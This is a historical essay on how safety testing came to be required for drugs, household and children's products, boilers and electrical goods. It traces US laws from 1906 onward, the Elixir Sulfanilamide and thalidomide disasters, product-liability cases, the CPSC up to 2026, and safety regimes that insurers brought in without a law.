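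A drug shortage in Britain helped to establish the randomised trial. After the Second World War, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill was to test a new antibiotic, streptomycin, against tuberculosis. The country could not afford enough for every patient, which made it defensible to choose at random who would get the drug. Random choice also stopped doctors from picking their healthier patients for treatment, which would have made the drug look more effective than it was. American researchers had plenty of streptomycin and treated their patients more effectively, but their data were less conclusive. No statute required Hill's trial, whose results came out in 1948, or the far larger trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine that an American charity paid for six years later. In that trial, more than 600,000 children received either the vaccine or a dummy injection.

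Good trials of the drugs that companies sold were still unusual. In 1951 one expert estimated that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group, meaning patients who did not get the new drug and could be compared with those who did. The best evidence on drugs sold before 1962 comes from a later government review, in which expert panels examined about 16,500 manufacturers' claims about some 4,000 products. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), 70 per cent of the claims lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 of the drugs, about one in nine, were effective for every use their makers claimed.

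Those figures do not count trials directly. A drug might have a sound trial behind one claim and nothing behind three others, and the panels sometimes relied on their members' clinical experience, so some claims passed without a trial. Freis, who chaired a panel on heart and circulation drugs, wrote in *Cardiovascular Drugs* (1970) that well-designed controlled trials were "nonexistent in several categories". They were especially scarce for drugs meant to relieve symptoms such as angina. Controlled trials mattered a great deal for these drugs, since half the patients on a placebo in one angina trial reported fewer attacks. But Freis found the evidence good or excellent for digitalis and many drugs for high blood pressure. Doctors and companies could run proper trials when they took enough interest, but companies could sell drugs without them.

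### A poison that broke no testing rule

The first general federal law on medicines, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, dealt mainly with labels. Manufacturers had to list certain dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, but did not have to test anything. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act covered false statements about what a drug contained, but not false claims that it cured cancer. Congress then banned false claims "intended to defraud", so the government had to prove the seller knew the drug was worthless.

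In the 1930s the FDA tried to use that ban against Banbar, a horsetail remedy that some diabetics were taking instead of insulin. The maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The government still lost, because the court did not think the maker had meant to defraud anyone.

Sulfanilamide, by contrast, was an excellent drug. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that sulfanilamide would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as an antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, before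 sending out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Tests on a few animals would have shown that it was lethal, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, and almost the entire FDA field force of 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The only legal ground for seizing the bottles was the word "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the company would have broken no federal law. An FDA agent who visited the factory remarked on its "total lack of testing facilities", according to Time.

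Congress had been arguing for years over a replacement for the 1906 Act. The deaths revived the stalled bill, and legislators added a section on new drugs with relatively little discussion. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that it had tested a new drug for safety by "all methods reasonably applicable". If the agency did not respond within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug.

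The Act did not specify any tests or require animal studies before human ones. It also did not require manufacturers to show that a drug worked, although officials sometimes rejected an ineffective drug for a deadly disease on the ground that relying on it was unsafe. FDA officials told the manufacturer of Lutrexin, a drug for preventing miscarriage, that the studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims. They still allowed the drug on to the market in 1953 because they could judge it only on safety.

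### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

The United States had already had a law on testing drugs for safety for 22 years when thalidomide reached the FDA, and that law is the reason the drug did not go on general sale there. Popular accounts wrongly credit thalidomide with bringing about the country's first such law. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, describes the sequence of events.

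In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than science, and she wanted data on long-term toxicity because people would take a sedative repeatedly. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60-day review period ended, which kept it from taking effect automatically.

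Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that thalidomide might damage nerves in the hands and feet. During the war she had studied how drugs pass through the placenta, so she asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Merrell appealed to her superiors, but they supported her. Late that year, doctors in West Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

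Thalidomide caused birth defects in 8,000 to 10,000 children worldwide, by Swann's estimate, but in only about 17 born in the United States. The low American number was partly luck, because Kelsey did not discover the danger and the 1938 Act did not require any test that would have revealed it. She held the drug up until the news arrived from abroad. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who investigated the disaster in Europe, was convinced that American regulators would have approved the drug. Still, the Act gave Kelsey the power to wait, whereas a court could not have acted until someone was hurt.

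Some Americans took thalidomide anyway. While the application was pending, the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients in what were supposedly clinical trials. The agency had assumed a few dozen doctors were involved. It had hardly used its authority to make rules for experimental drugs, and many patients did not know the drug was experimental. Tantibanchachai counts at least 207 pregnant women among the patients, while Swann says more than 600. About ten of the affected births resulted from this distribution. In the other seven or so, the parents had brought the drug in from abroad.

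The law that followed had started as an attack on prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much. When companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, people started asking about the research. The FDA's chief counsel, William Goodrich, later recalled that it often amounted to a company doctor giving samples to a local physician and getting back a letter saying that eight patients had taken the drug and "all got along fine". A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that most research fails, but complained that the companies "market so many of their failures".

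Kefauver's 1961 bill was unlikely to pass. The industry, the AMA and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it. In July 1962 Kefauver and his staff gave the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post*. Both houses of Congress unanimously passed a revised bill on 2 October, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The revised bill left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices and patents.

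The 1962 amendments required companies to wait for the agency's approval before selling a new drug. Previously, they could start selling if the agency failed to reply in time. Patients in trials now had to give informed consent, and manufacturers had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Kefauver's hearings had brought the problem of ineffective drugs to Congress's attention, but the amendments won enough votes to pass because of the thalidomide disaster.

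### Deciding what counted as a proper trial

Congress had not defined "adequate" or "well-controlled". For several years, companies learned what the FDA would accept mainly from its rejection letters. The definition eventually came from a dispute over old drugs. The amendments required the agency to check the effectiveness of every drug it had cleared on safety grounds since 1938. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to organise the expert panels whose findings the Supreme Court later cited.

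Removing the failures from the market was harder. Manufacturers were entitled to a hearing before they lost an approval, and there were thousands of products. Upjohn and other companies obtained court orders that delayed the first withdrawals. In September 1969 the agency issued rules that defined a proper trial and denied a hearing to any company without one. A court blocked the rules because the agency had not given proper notice, so it reissued them on 8 May 1970.

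Under those rules, a study needed a written plan with a clear aim, a method of choosing and grouping patients that minimised bias, and a suitable analysis of the results. It also needed a comparison group, which could be patients who received no treatment, patients on a placebo, patients on a treatment known to work, or past patients whose illness had followed a predictable course, as in childhood leukaemia. Randomised, double-blind trials, in which neither doctor nor patient knows who is getting the drug, became the standard by which experts judged other designs, though the rules did not strictly require them. Uncontrolled studies could support a claim but could not establish it alone.

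The Supreme Court upheld the FDA's approach in 1973, and the agency eventually took more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and drug combinations off the market. As with the crash-test dummy in car testing, the legal duty to test had limited effect until officials specified the test.

Approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 in the following decade, and opponents said the requirement to prove effectiveness made medicines scarcer and more expensive. The comparison overstates the loss, because many of the earlier drugs did not do what their makers claimed, but some of the missing drugs would probably have been useful.

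### When the lawsuits paid

Massengill had begun settling lawsuits over the elixir with victims' families by about December 1937, and the highest payment so far was $2,000, according to Time's *Medicine*. By October 1938 relatives had collected more than $150,000, about nine times the $16,800 fine Massengill had just accepted for mislabelling the drug, according to Time's *Medicine* (1938). But the new Act took effect before anyone could tell whether these payments would make other firms test their drugs, so drug safety is also a censored case.

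The elixir case is still hard to explain for anyone who expects liability to lead to testing. The victims fell ill within days, the cause was plain, and the company could pay. Even a 1 per cent chance of paying $150,000 is an expected loss of $1,500, and an animal test would have cost far less. Massengill therefore had a financial reason to test, like the heater firm with full liability, but apparently nobody there thought of the danger. Massengill himself said that the company could not have foreseen the results and bore no responsibility, though Watkins killed himself after learning of the deaths.

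A defender of liability could argue that Massengill was unusually careless, and that better firms tested their drugs partly because they feared being sued. That may be true, but those firms also wanted to protect their reputation with doctors, and it is hard to separate the two motives.

Courts had more time to influence the testing of vaccines, which had needed a federal licence since 1902. In April 1955, shortly after the government licensed Salk's polio vaccine, some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California were found to contain live virus. These batches led to more than 150 cases of paralysis and ten deaths among vaccinated children and the people around them. The government suspended the vaccination programme in May and brought in stricter tests for live virus within weeks.

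In January 1958, the first jury to reach a verdict found that Cutter had not been negligent, but awarded damages because the company had broken an implied promise that the vaccine was safe. An appeals court upheld the award in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* in 1960, five years after the tests had changed. The ruling may have made manufacturers more careful, since a firm could now follow accepted procedures and still have to pay damages. It also gave them a reason to stop making vaccines, as litigation did again in the 1980s.

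The case for crediting liability is stronger with MER/29, a cholesterol drug that Merrell sold from 1960 until April 1962. The drug caused cataracts and hair loss. Merrell had tested it on animals, as the 1938 Act required, but had falsified some of the results. FDA inspectors uncovered this after a tip that began with a former laboratory worker. In 1964 the company and its parent, Richardson-Merrell, pleaded no contest to criminal charges and paid an $80,000 fine.

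Patients filed roughly 1,500 lawsuits, and their lawyers pooled documents and expert witnesses. Most of the cases settled during the 1960s. In *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell* (1967), a California appeals court upheld $175,000 in compensation for one patient and $250,000 in punitive damages. This case alone cost the company over five times as much as the criminal fine. A Federal Judicial Center survey of 50 groups of mass injury cases described the MER/29 and thalidomide litigation as "modest-sized", but it made faking a safety test much more expensive. The lawsuits did not create the duty to test, and the 1962 amendments had already tightened the rules before the company paid most of the money.

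In the United States, most families who sued Richardson-Merrell over thalidomide settled privately, and the first jury award came in 1971, nine years after Congress had acted.

### Britain and West Germany

Britain and West Germany had no equivalent of the 1938 Act when thalidomide went on sale. Both took years after the disaster to introduce compulsory approval, so lawsuits there in principle had more time to influence testing.

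| Country | Main thalidomide settlements | Evidence of safety before sale | Proof of effectiveness before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly private; first jury award in 1971 | Compulsory from 1938 | Compulsory from 1962; detailed rules in 1970 |
| Britain | 1968 and 1973 | Voluntary review from 1964; compulsory licences from 1971 | Compulsory from 1971 |
| West Germany | 1970 | Test reports from 1964; compulsory approval from 1978 | Compulsory from 1978 |

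Thalidomide affected about 450 British children. Between 1962 and 1966 the parents of 70 of them sued Distillers, the drinks company that had sold the drug in Britain. The parents had to prove negligence, which meant showing that a careful company would have tested a sedative on pregnant animals in the late 1950s, when some firms did such tests but many did not. English law had also not settled whether a child could sue for an injury suffered before birth. Given these uncertainties, 65 of the families settled in 1968 for 40 per cent of what they might have won in court.

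Most of the others waited until 1973, when Distillers agreed to pay about £20 million. The *Sunday Times* had been campaigning for the families, and shareholders and shops had put pressure on the company. Distillers had faced the threat of a verdict for a decade without making an offer of that size, so publicity was probably a major reason it agreed.

British drug testing had changed well before either settlement. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which began reviewing new products in January 1964. It had no legal powers, but the manufacturers' associations promised that their members would not start trials or sell a new drug without its agreement, and companies generally complied. The Medicines Act of 1968 replaced this arrangement with compulsory licences from September 1971. Pending lawsuits may have encouraged firms to cooperate, but firms also knew that legislation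 was likely, and few doctors would have wanted to prescribe a drug the committee had rejected.

West Germany had passed its first national drug law in 1961, just before the disaster became public. The law required manufacturers to register new medicines but not to prove them safe or effective. A 1964 amendment made them submit reports of animal and clinical tests for new substances. Chemie Grünenthal, which made the drug, agreed to pay the families only in April 1970, when it promised 100 million marks during a long criminal trial of its staff. The court ended the trial that December without a verdict.

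West Germany was the only one of the three countries where the main thalidomide settlement came before compulsory approval, by nearly eight years. But companies had already been legally required to report tests for six years when Grünenthal settled, and European directives were pushing member states towards approval systems. The German drug law of 1976, which took effect in 1978, combined compulsory approval of new drugs with strict liability for serious injuries, and required manufacturers to have insurance or another guarantee to cover claims.

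## How did household products come to be tested for safety?

Congress began regulating the safety of household goods much as it had medicines, after people died, but it did so one product at a time. By 1960 federal law covered flammable clothing, refrigerator doors and the labels on household chemicals, but not ladders, lawnmowers or glass doors. Congress did not require outside laboratories to test any broad class of household goods before sale until 2008, and that requirement covered only children's products.

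### One product at a time

| Year | Law | Danger | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Flammable Fabrics Act | Clothes that burned very quickly | Cloth had to pass a burning test |
| 1956 | Refrigerator Safety Act | Children suffocating in old refrigerators | Doors had to open from the inside |
| 1960 | Federal Hazardous Substances Labeling Act | Poisonous or flammable household chemicals | Warning labels |
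| 1969 | Child Protection and Toy Safety Act | Toys that could cut, shock or burn | The government could ban a dangerous toy |
| 1970 | Poison Prevention Packaging Act | Children swallowing medicines and chemicals | Packaging that most young children could not open |

Even with these laws, few household products were under any safety rule (Kelman, 1974, *Regulation by the numbers*). According to the committee chairman at a Senate Committee on Commerce hearing (*National Commission on Product Safety*, 1970), the 1953 Act followed the deaths of several young women in very flammable imported sweaters. States and cities had their own laws on products such as bedding, matches and exploding golf balls, often passed after a local tragedy.

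Some of the federal laws led to careful tests. To find out what kind of door a trapped child could open, government researchers shut about 200 children aged two to five in a mock refrigerator and watched how they tried to get out. For the 1970 Act, officials had a panel of 200 children, most of them four or nearly four years old, try to open each type of package. A package passed only if at least 85 per cent of the children failed to open it in the first five minutes. But Congress acted only after somebody had noticed a pattern of deaths, and each law applied only to the products it was written for.

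### What the National Commission found

In 1967 Congress created the National Commission on Product Safety to assess how well industry, government and the common law (law made by judges, including most tort law) protected people from hazardous household products. President Johnson appointed its seven members in March 1968. The chairman, Arnold Elkind, was a personal-injury lawyer from New York, and another member, Hugh Ray, ran the testing laboratories of the retailer Sears until 1970.

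The commissioners held 22 days of hearings, according to the conference paper *Governing Safety*. Trade associations, retailers and Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body with roots in fire insurance, described their programmes for testing and certifying appliances and argued that industry could regulate itself. The commissioners disagreed. In June 1970 they reported that incidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans in the home each year, permanently disabling 110,000 and killing 30,000.

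Those figures count injuries connected with a product, so they include people who fell off sound ladders. Even Elkind, a strong supporter of a comprehensive safety law, told the Senate that it might prevent only 10 to 20 per cent of the injuries and deaths. That would still save 3,000 to 6,000 lives a year.

The commissioners found unreasonably dangerous models in 16 types of product, including colour televisions, glass bottles and wringer washing machines. Glass in doors and similar places injured about 150,000 people a year, although safety glass was already available. Many of the products had voluntary safety standards, but Elkind said some industries seemed to accept as a standard "whatever was a little better than shoddy". Manufacturers wrote the standards by consensus, which let the least responsible firms hold back the rest, and nobody could enforce them.

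The commissioners had a higher opinion of independent laboratories, whose certification gave consumers substantial protection. But the laboratories depended financially on the goodwill of the manufacturers whose products they judged. Manufacturers got some seals of approval from their own industry association, or in return for buying advertising, and shoppers tended to overestimate what the seals meant.

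The commissioners concluded that "the common law puts no reliable restraint upon product hazards". Elkind told the senators that courts were getting better at compensating victims but that losing a case seldom led a manufacturer to take preventive measures. Injured people had to know they could sue, and small claims, as in the heater example, would not cover the cost of technical evidence. Some manufacturers found it cheaper to fight claims, even valid ones, than to remove the hazard, and most had insurance or the protection of incorporation. Only a few of the largest manufacturers had a coherent safety engineering programme.

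Hot-water vaporizers, used to ease children's breathing, fit this account. In *McCormack v. Hankscraft* (1967), the Minnesota Supreme Court reinstated a $150,000 verdict for a young girl who had tipped one over and scalded herself. The manufacturer had already known of similar accidents. Three years later, Elkind was still describing vaporizers that heated water to about 180 degrees Fahrenheit and burned children who knocked them over.

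This was an informed judgment, as the commissioners did not compare products that attracted many suits with products that attracted few. Strict liability was only seven years old in California and had not yet reached many other states. The commissioners wanted every state to adopt it, and they wanted triple damages against manufacturers who knowingly broke a federal standard, so they evidently thought stronger liability would do more. Claims and insurance premiums rose sharply later in the 1970s, and an inquiry at the end of that decade might well have found more firms with safety programmes. One commissioner, Michael Pertschuk, was also chief counsel to the Senate committee that would handle the new law, which may have inclined him to favour legislation. But the commission also included a personal-injury lawyer, who had no obvious reason to understate the effect of lawsuits.

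Publicity seems to have worked faster. The National Commission could not order anyone to change a product, but several industries changed their products after its hearings drew attention to a hazard.

### The 1972 Act and its three standards

President Nixon signed the Consumer Product Safety Act in October 1972. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened the following May, with authority over almost every product in the home that other safety laws did not cover. It could set standards, ban a product that no workable standard would make safe enough, and order recalls. It also took over enforcement of the earlier single-product laws.

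The Act did not require every product to be tested. The National Commission had rejected government testing of every product before sale as far too expensive. When Senator Norris Cotton suggested that lawnmowers and other appliances might go through an approval process like the one for new drugs, Elkind gave the same answer. Rubin, a former CPSC employee, notes in the 1991 article *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety?* that nobody has to consult the agency before launching a product.

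The Act required testing only for products covered by a standard. The manufacturer of such a product had to certify that it met the standard, based on a test or a "reasonable testing program". The National Commission had wanted the agency to be able to require tests by accredited independent laboratories, but the Act let manufacturers do their own.

Safety testing therefore depended on how many standards the agency issued. By 30 June 1977, after four years, it had issued three under the Act, for swimming pool slides, architectural glass and matchbooks (Comptroller General of the United States, *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster*, 1977). They took an average of 834 days, although the law allowed 330. The three products accounted for 75,500 of the roughly 8 million product-related injuries that hospital emergency rooms treated in 1976, or less than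 1 per cent.

The auditors blamed much of the delay on the way the agency worked. Under the Act, outsiders were invited to draft standards, and the agency's staff attended the drafting but did not intervene, sometimes even when they saw problems. The agency's injury data often did not show how a product had hurt someone, which test designers need to know. The agency also had no criteria for deciding which products to address first. A standard for aluminium wiring had been in preparation for some time when a court ruled in March 1977 that the agency had no authority over such wiring.

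The auditors' count is a little unfair, because it leaves out rules under the older laws. In November 1974 a federal court held that the agency had to try to write general rules on dangerous mechanical toys instead of judging them one by one. *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a 1975 article in the Indiana Law Review, reports that two months later the agency published test methods that imitated normal play and the damage a child might do. As in the airbag case, a lawsuit brought testing closer by forcing a regulator to use its powers. But the methods only set out how the government would judge a toy, and manufacturers did not have to run the tests themselves.

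In the 1980s the 1972 Act probably did more for liability than for testing. Congress told the agency in 1981 to rely on voluntary standards wherever possible, and the agency completed few rules in the following decade. Recalls became its most important activity. Rubin cites estimates that a company lost between 5.4 and 6.9 per cent of its net worth when it recalled a product, and he suspects that some of the loss reflected fear of lawsuits. Plaintiffs' lawyers were among the main users of the agency's accident reports. Some courts let injured people sue a company for failing to report a hazard to the agency, according to Griffin, in *Swenson v. Emerson Electric Co*, though federal appeals courts later mostly rejected such claims.

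Rubin also wrote that there was no reliable public evidence that any of the agency's policies had saved lives, and he thought abolishing the agency would be an improvement. Later evidence indicates that at least one rule did save lives. In 1996 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency, estimated that child-resistant packaging for prescription medicines had prevented about 460 deaths of young children since 1974.

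### The lawnmower

In 1970 the National Commission estimated that rotary mowers, which cut with a horizontally spinning blade, injured 140,000 people a year, some of them bystanders hit by stones. The industry had adopted a voluntary safety standard about ten years earlier, but the commissioners still found some models unreasonably hazardous.

When people injured by mowers sued, defendants argued that anyone can see a mower is dangerous. In 1965 a federal court in Indiana remarked that it was not negligent to sell an axe or a power saw, because the dangers were obvious. In *Luque v. McLean* (1972), a man had slipped on wet grass and his hand had gone into an unguarded opening at the front of a mower. The jury found against him after the judge told them that he could win only if he had been unaware of the defect. California's supreme court rejected this defence for strict liability and ordered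 a new trial. New York's highest court kept a similar rule until 1976.

Most mower injuries were also too small to sue over. According to the court ruling on the mower standard, published by Justia, blade contact alone injured 77,000 people a year and cost about $253 million, not counting pain and suffering. That is an average of about $3,300 per injury, well below the $6,000 burn in the heater example. Claims for severed fingers and toes were worth far more, so the suits that reached court came mainly from a minority of the victims.

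In 1973 the manufacturers' trade association, the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute, asked the new CPSC for a compulsory mower standard. *Luque* had been decided only a year earlier, so fear of lawsuits may have been one reason. But CPSC was likely to regulate mowers anyway, and a federal rule would bind cheaper competitors and replace differing state laws. CPSC accepted an offer from Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, to draft the standard. The drafting committees were to cover every hazard on CPSC's list, including the blade, thrown objects, tipping, hot surfaces and electric shock.

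The final rule was narrower. CPSC's *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers* put off action on thrown objects and left out riding mowers. The standard, published in February 1979, had two main tests. In one, a tester pushes a foot-shaped probe under the edge of the housing, and the probe must not reach the blade's path. In the other, the blade must stop within three seconds of the user releasing a control on the handle. Manufacturers also had to fit a warning label.

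The trade association that had asked for a standard then challenged this one in court, along with several manufacturers and a consumer. In 1980 a federal appeals court upheld most of it, including the three-second limit, but struck down the foot test for the grass discharge chute because the agency had too little evidence of injuries there. In 1981 Congress made the agency accept a cheaper design that stops the engine as well as the blade. According to CPSC's text of the rule, the performance tests applied to mowers made after 30 June 1982, nine years after the industry's petition.

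People could sue throughout, and *Luque* made those lawsuits easier to win. But the control that stops the blade when the user lets go became standard on new mowers only with the federal rule. The 1970s were too short a period to show what *Luque* would have done without the rule, so mowers are another product for which the effect of liability alone is unknown.

### Lead paint and the 2008 law

The United States banned lead paint on toys in 1978. Lead damages children's brains, but the law relied on manufacturers to comply and on inspectors to catch those who did not. In 2006 a four-year-old boy in Minneapolis died after swallowing a lead charm that had come free with a pair of Reebok shoes. In June 2007 the toy company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden railway toys, and in August Mattel recalled nearly a million Fisher-Price toys. Factories in China had used lead paint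 on both companies' toys.

Mattel was rich, famous and easy to sue, and it already had its own testing laboratories, but liability did not make it careful because the harm was so hard to prove. A child who sucks a painted toy may lose a little intelligence over several years, and no parent can prove that one toy was responsible. The families who sued Mattel over the recalls mostly wanted refunds and blood tests, and the company did not settle with them until after Congress had acted. It responded much sooner to the bad publicity, promising within weeks of the first recall to check every batch of paint.

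The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act passed the House of Representatives by 424 votes to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it on 14 August 2008. It enacted for children's products what the National Commission had proposed in 1970. If a safety rule applies to a product for children aged 12 or under, a laboratory that the agency has accepted must test samples before the product goes on sale, and again after any important change. The manufacturer or importer then certifies the product based on that test. A company can use its own laboratory only if it convinces the agency that managers cannot influence the results, as Mattel did in 2009. The Act also made the industry's voluntary toy standard compulsory and cut the permitted level of lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90.

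Outside testing for lead paint became compulsory in December 2008. The agency postponed much of the other testing, in some cases until the end of 2011, partly because small workshops complained that laboratory fees would ruin them. Congress gave the smallest makers some relief in 2011.

Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011, and recalls for lead fell from 19 to 4. The fall is encouraging, but recalls depend on how hard inspectors look as well as on how many toys are dangerous. Manufacturers and large shops had also tightened their own checks after the scandal, so the Act was not the only cause. The Act also led to a tougher standard for cribs, which from June 2011 stopped the sale of those with a side that slides down, because the side could come loose and trap a baby. The agency had linked these cribs to at least 32 deaths since 2000, a period when they were subject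 to both a voluntary standard and strict liability.

Liability had much longer to prompt safety testing of toys and cribs than of cars or drugs. By 2007, strict liability had applied to toys and cribs in most states for around thirty years, alongside a weak regulator. Large companies tested their products during that time, but not reliably enough to keep a long-banned paint off popular toys.

Compulsory tests also miss products whose sellers ignore the requirement. In autumn 2026 the online retailer SHEIN recalled baby rattles that violated the ban on small parts, according to CPSC's *SHEIN Distribution Corporation Recalls Baby Rattle and Teether Toy Sets*. Since July 2026, CPSC has required importers to file their certificates of compliance electronically, which makes suspicious shipments easier to identify (CPSC, 2026).

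### The Commission in 2025 and 2026

The National Commission wanted presidents to be able to remove commissioners only for good cause, so that the agency could stand up to industry and other parts of the government. Commissioners no longer have that protection. President Trump dismissed the three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, leaving two Republicans. A district court ordered their reinstatement in June, but the Supreme Court stayed the order, as Product Safety Letter reported. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overturned the 90-year-old precedent that had allowed Congress to protect members of such agencies from dismissal at will, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

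One of the two Republicans resigned in August 2025, after the pair had delegated most of their powers to Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, who ran the agency alone for the next year. Recalls and penalties continued, but according to Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* (2026), the law generally does not let the agency delegate its subpoena power, which it needs to force a company to hand over documents. The Senate confirmed two new commissioners by 51 votes to 47 in August 2026, as Product Law Perspective (2026) reported, and the agency regained its quorum when the second took office on 8 September. Feldman's term ran out in October, though the law lets him stay for up to another year.

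The administration also wants to move the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would take an act of Congress, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Ins and Outs of CPSC* (2025). The 2027 budget proposals repeat the plan and would give the agency $135 million and 459 staff. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* describes these as cuts of 10 and 14 per cent from 2025. More than 130 organisations signed a letter opposing the plan. The National Commission had warned in 1970 that safety programmes inside large departments tended to lose the competition for money and staff.

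Companies must still test children's products, and the agency says it is enforcing the law more vigorously than before. But former employees interviewed for Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* fear that the agency is weaker than ever. If they are right, a company that skips the required tests will be less likely to get caught.

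## When have insurers brought in testing without a law?

In 1894, fire insurers helped to start an outside laboratory that was testing electrical goods for American homes long before Congress set up the CPSC. No federal law required this testing. Boiler insurers had begun a similar system of inspection in 1866. These two cases are the best evidence that systematic testing can develop without a statute. In both, the insurers mainly wanted to avoid paying for damage to their customers' property, which they had to cover whether or not anyone sued.

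### Steam boilers

In the 1850s, American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Most people considered the explosions acts of God, and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two. Federal law had required inspections of steamboat boilers since 1838 but did not cover factories. The Polytechnic Club, a discussion group whose members went on to found an insurance company in Hartford, Connecticut, had the idea of selling inspection and insurance together. Munich Re explains that the insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and guarantee its quality. If an inspector missed a crack and the boiler exploded, the insurer would have to pay.

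English steam users first tried inspection alone. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, they formed an association in Manchester that inspected boilers but paid nothing if one blew up, as Fitch recounts in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916). Another English company combined inspection with insurance in 1859. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866 and had no American competitor for 17 years.

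Hartford's inspectors examined boilers inside and out, sounded the plates with a hammer, and checked the gauges and safety valves. The company would not insure a boiler until the owner had put it in good repair. Early premiums were between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, so a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. Fitch put the cost of inspection at about half of premium income, and warned that an insurer that tried to save on it risked a much larger rise in claims.

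Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869) printed Hartford's figures for February 1869. The company's inspectors examined 332 boilers that month and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They condemned four boilers as beyond repair. In one case of corrosion, the inspector's hammer went straight through a plate. Hartford had found many similar cases in places where the law already required annual inspections. Its inspections were more demanding than the public ones, which only had to include a hydraulic test. That test shows whether a boiler can hold water under pressure that day but does not reveal corrosion inside it.

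Within three years of its founding, Hartford had 2,500 boilers under its care. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. By 1916, thirteen companies were selling boiler insurance.

These figures don't show how many explosions the inspections prevented. Only one of the 2,500 boilers had an accident in February 1869, and the damage was slight, but Hartford had refused to insure the worst boilers. The dangerous defects are better evidence, because inspectors found them before the boilers failed.

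By the company's own account in Munich Re's *The Company*, "Hartford Standards" quickly became the usual specifications for designing and maintaining boilers. An explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, still killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts adopted compulsory rules for boilers in 1907, about forty years after insurers began enforcing their own standards. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code that many states later made law.

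Most railway locomotive boilers were uninsured, and Fitch reported that they had an exceptionally bad record of explosions. A few years before 1916, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, began to control their design, construction and inspection. Fitch then saw a noticeable fall in explosions, but had only a year or two of data. Inspection seems to have worked whether an insurer or a regulator required it, but only the regulator could impose it on railways that did not want insurance.

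### Electrical goods

Insurers did not always see the value of testing. Around 1890 William Merrill, an electrical inspector for an association of fire insurers in Boston, proposed that it examine new electrical equipment before the public could buy it. The association turned him down, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories.

Merrill got another chance at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The organisers had run miles of electrical wiring through buildings faced with plaster and jute, and the fire insurers considered refusing to cover the site. In response, the fair's director strengthened the fire brigade and agreed to stricter inspections. The insurers brought in Merrill to check the wiring and exhibits, and issued the policies partly because of what he found.

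Two regional insurers' organisations then supported a small laboratory above a Chicago fire station, which Merrill opened with $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In the first test, in March 1894, he confirmed a claim that an asbestos paper was fireproof but rejected a claim that it was non-absorbent. The following year he and his staff ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

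A manufacturer applied to the laboratory, sent in the product and paid a fee whether it passed or not. The engineers then tried to make it fail, for example by burning, corroding or dropping it. In 1916 this took a month on average, and about half of the products passed. A council of outside experts had to approve each result. From 1906 the laboratory also issued labels for individual goods, and its inspectors checked that goods leaving the factory matched the tested sample.

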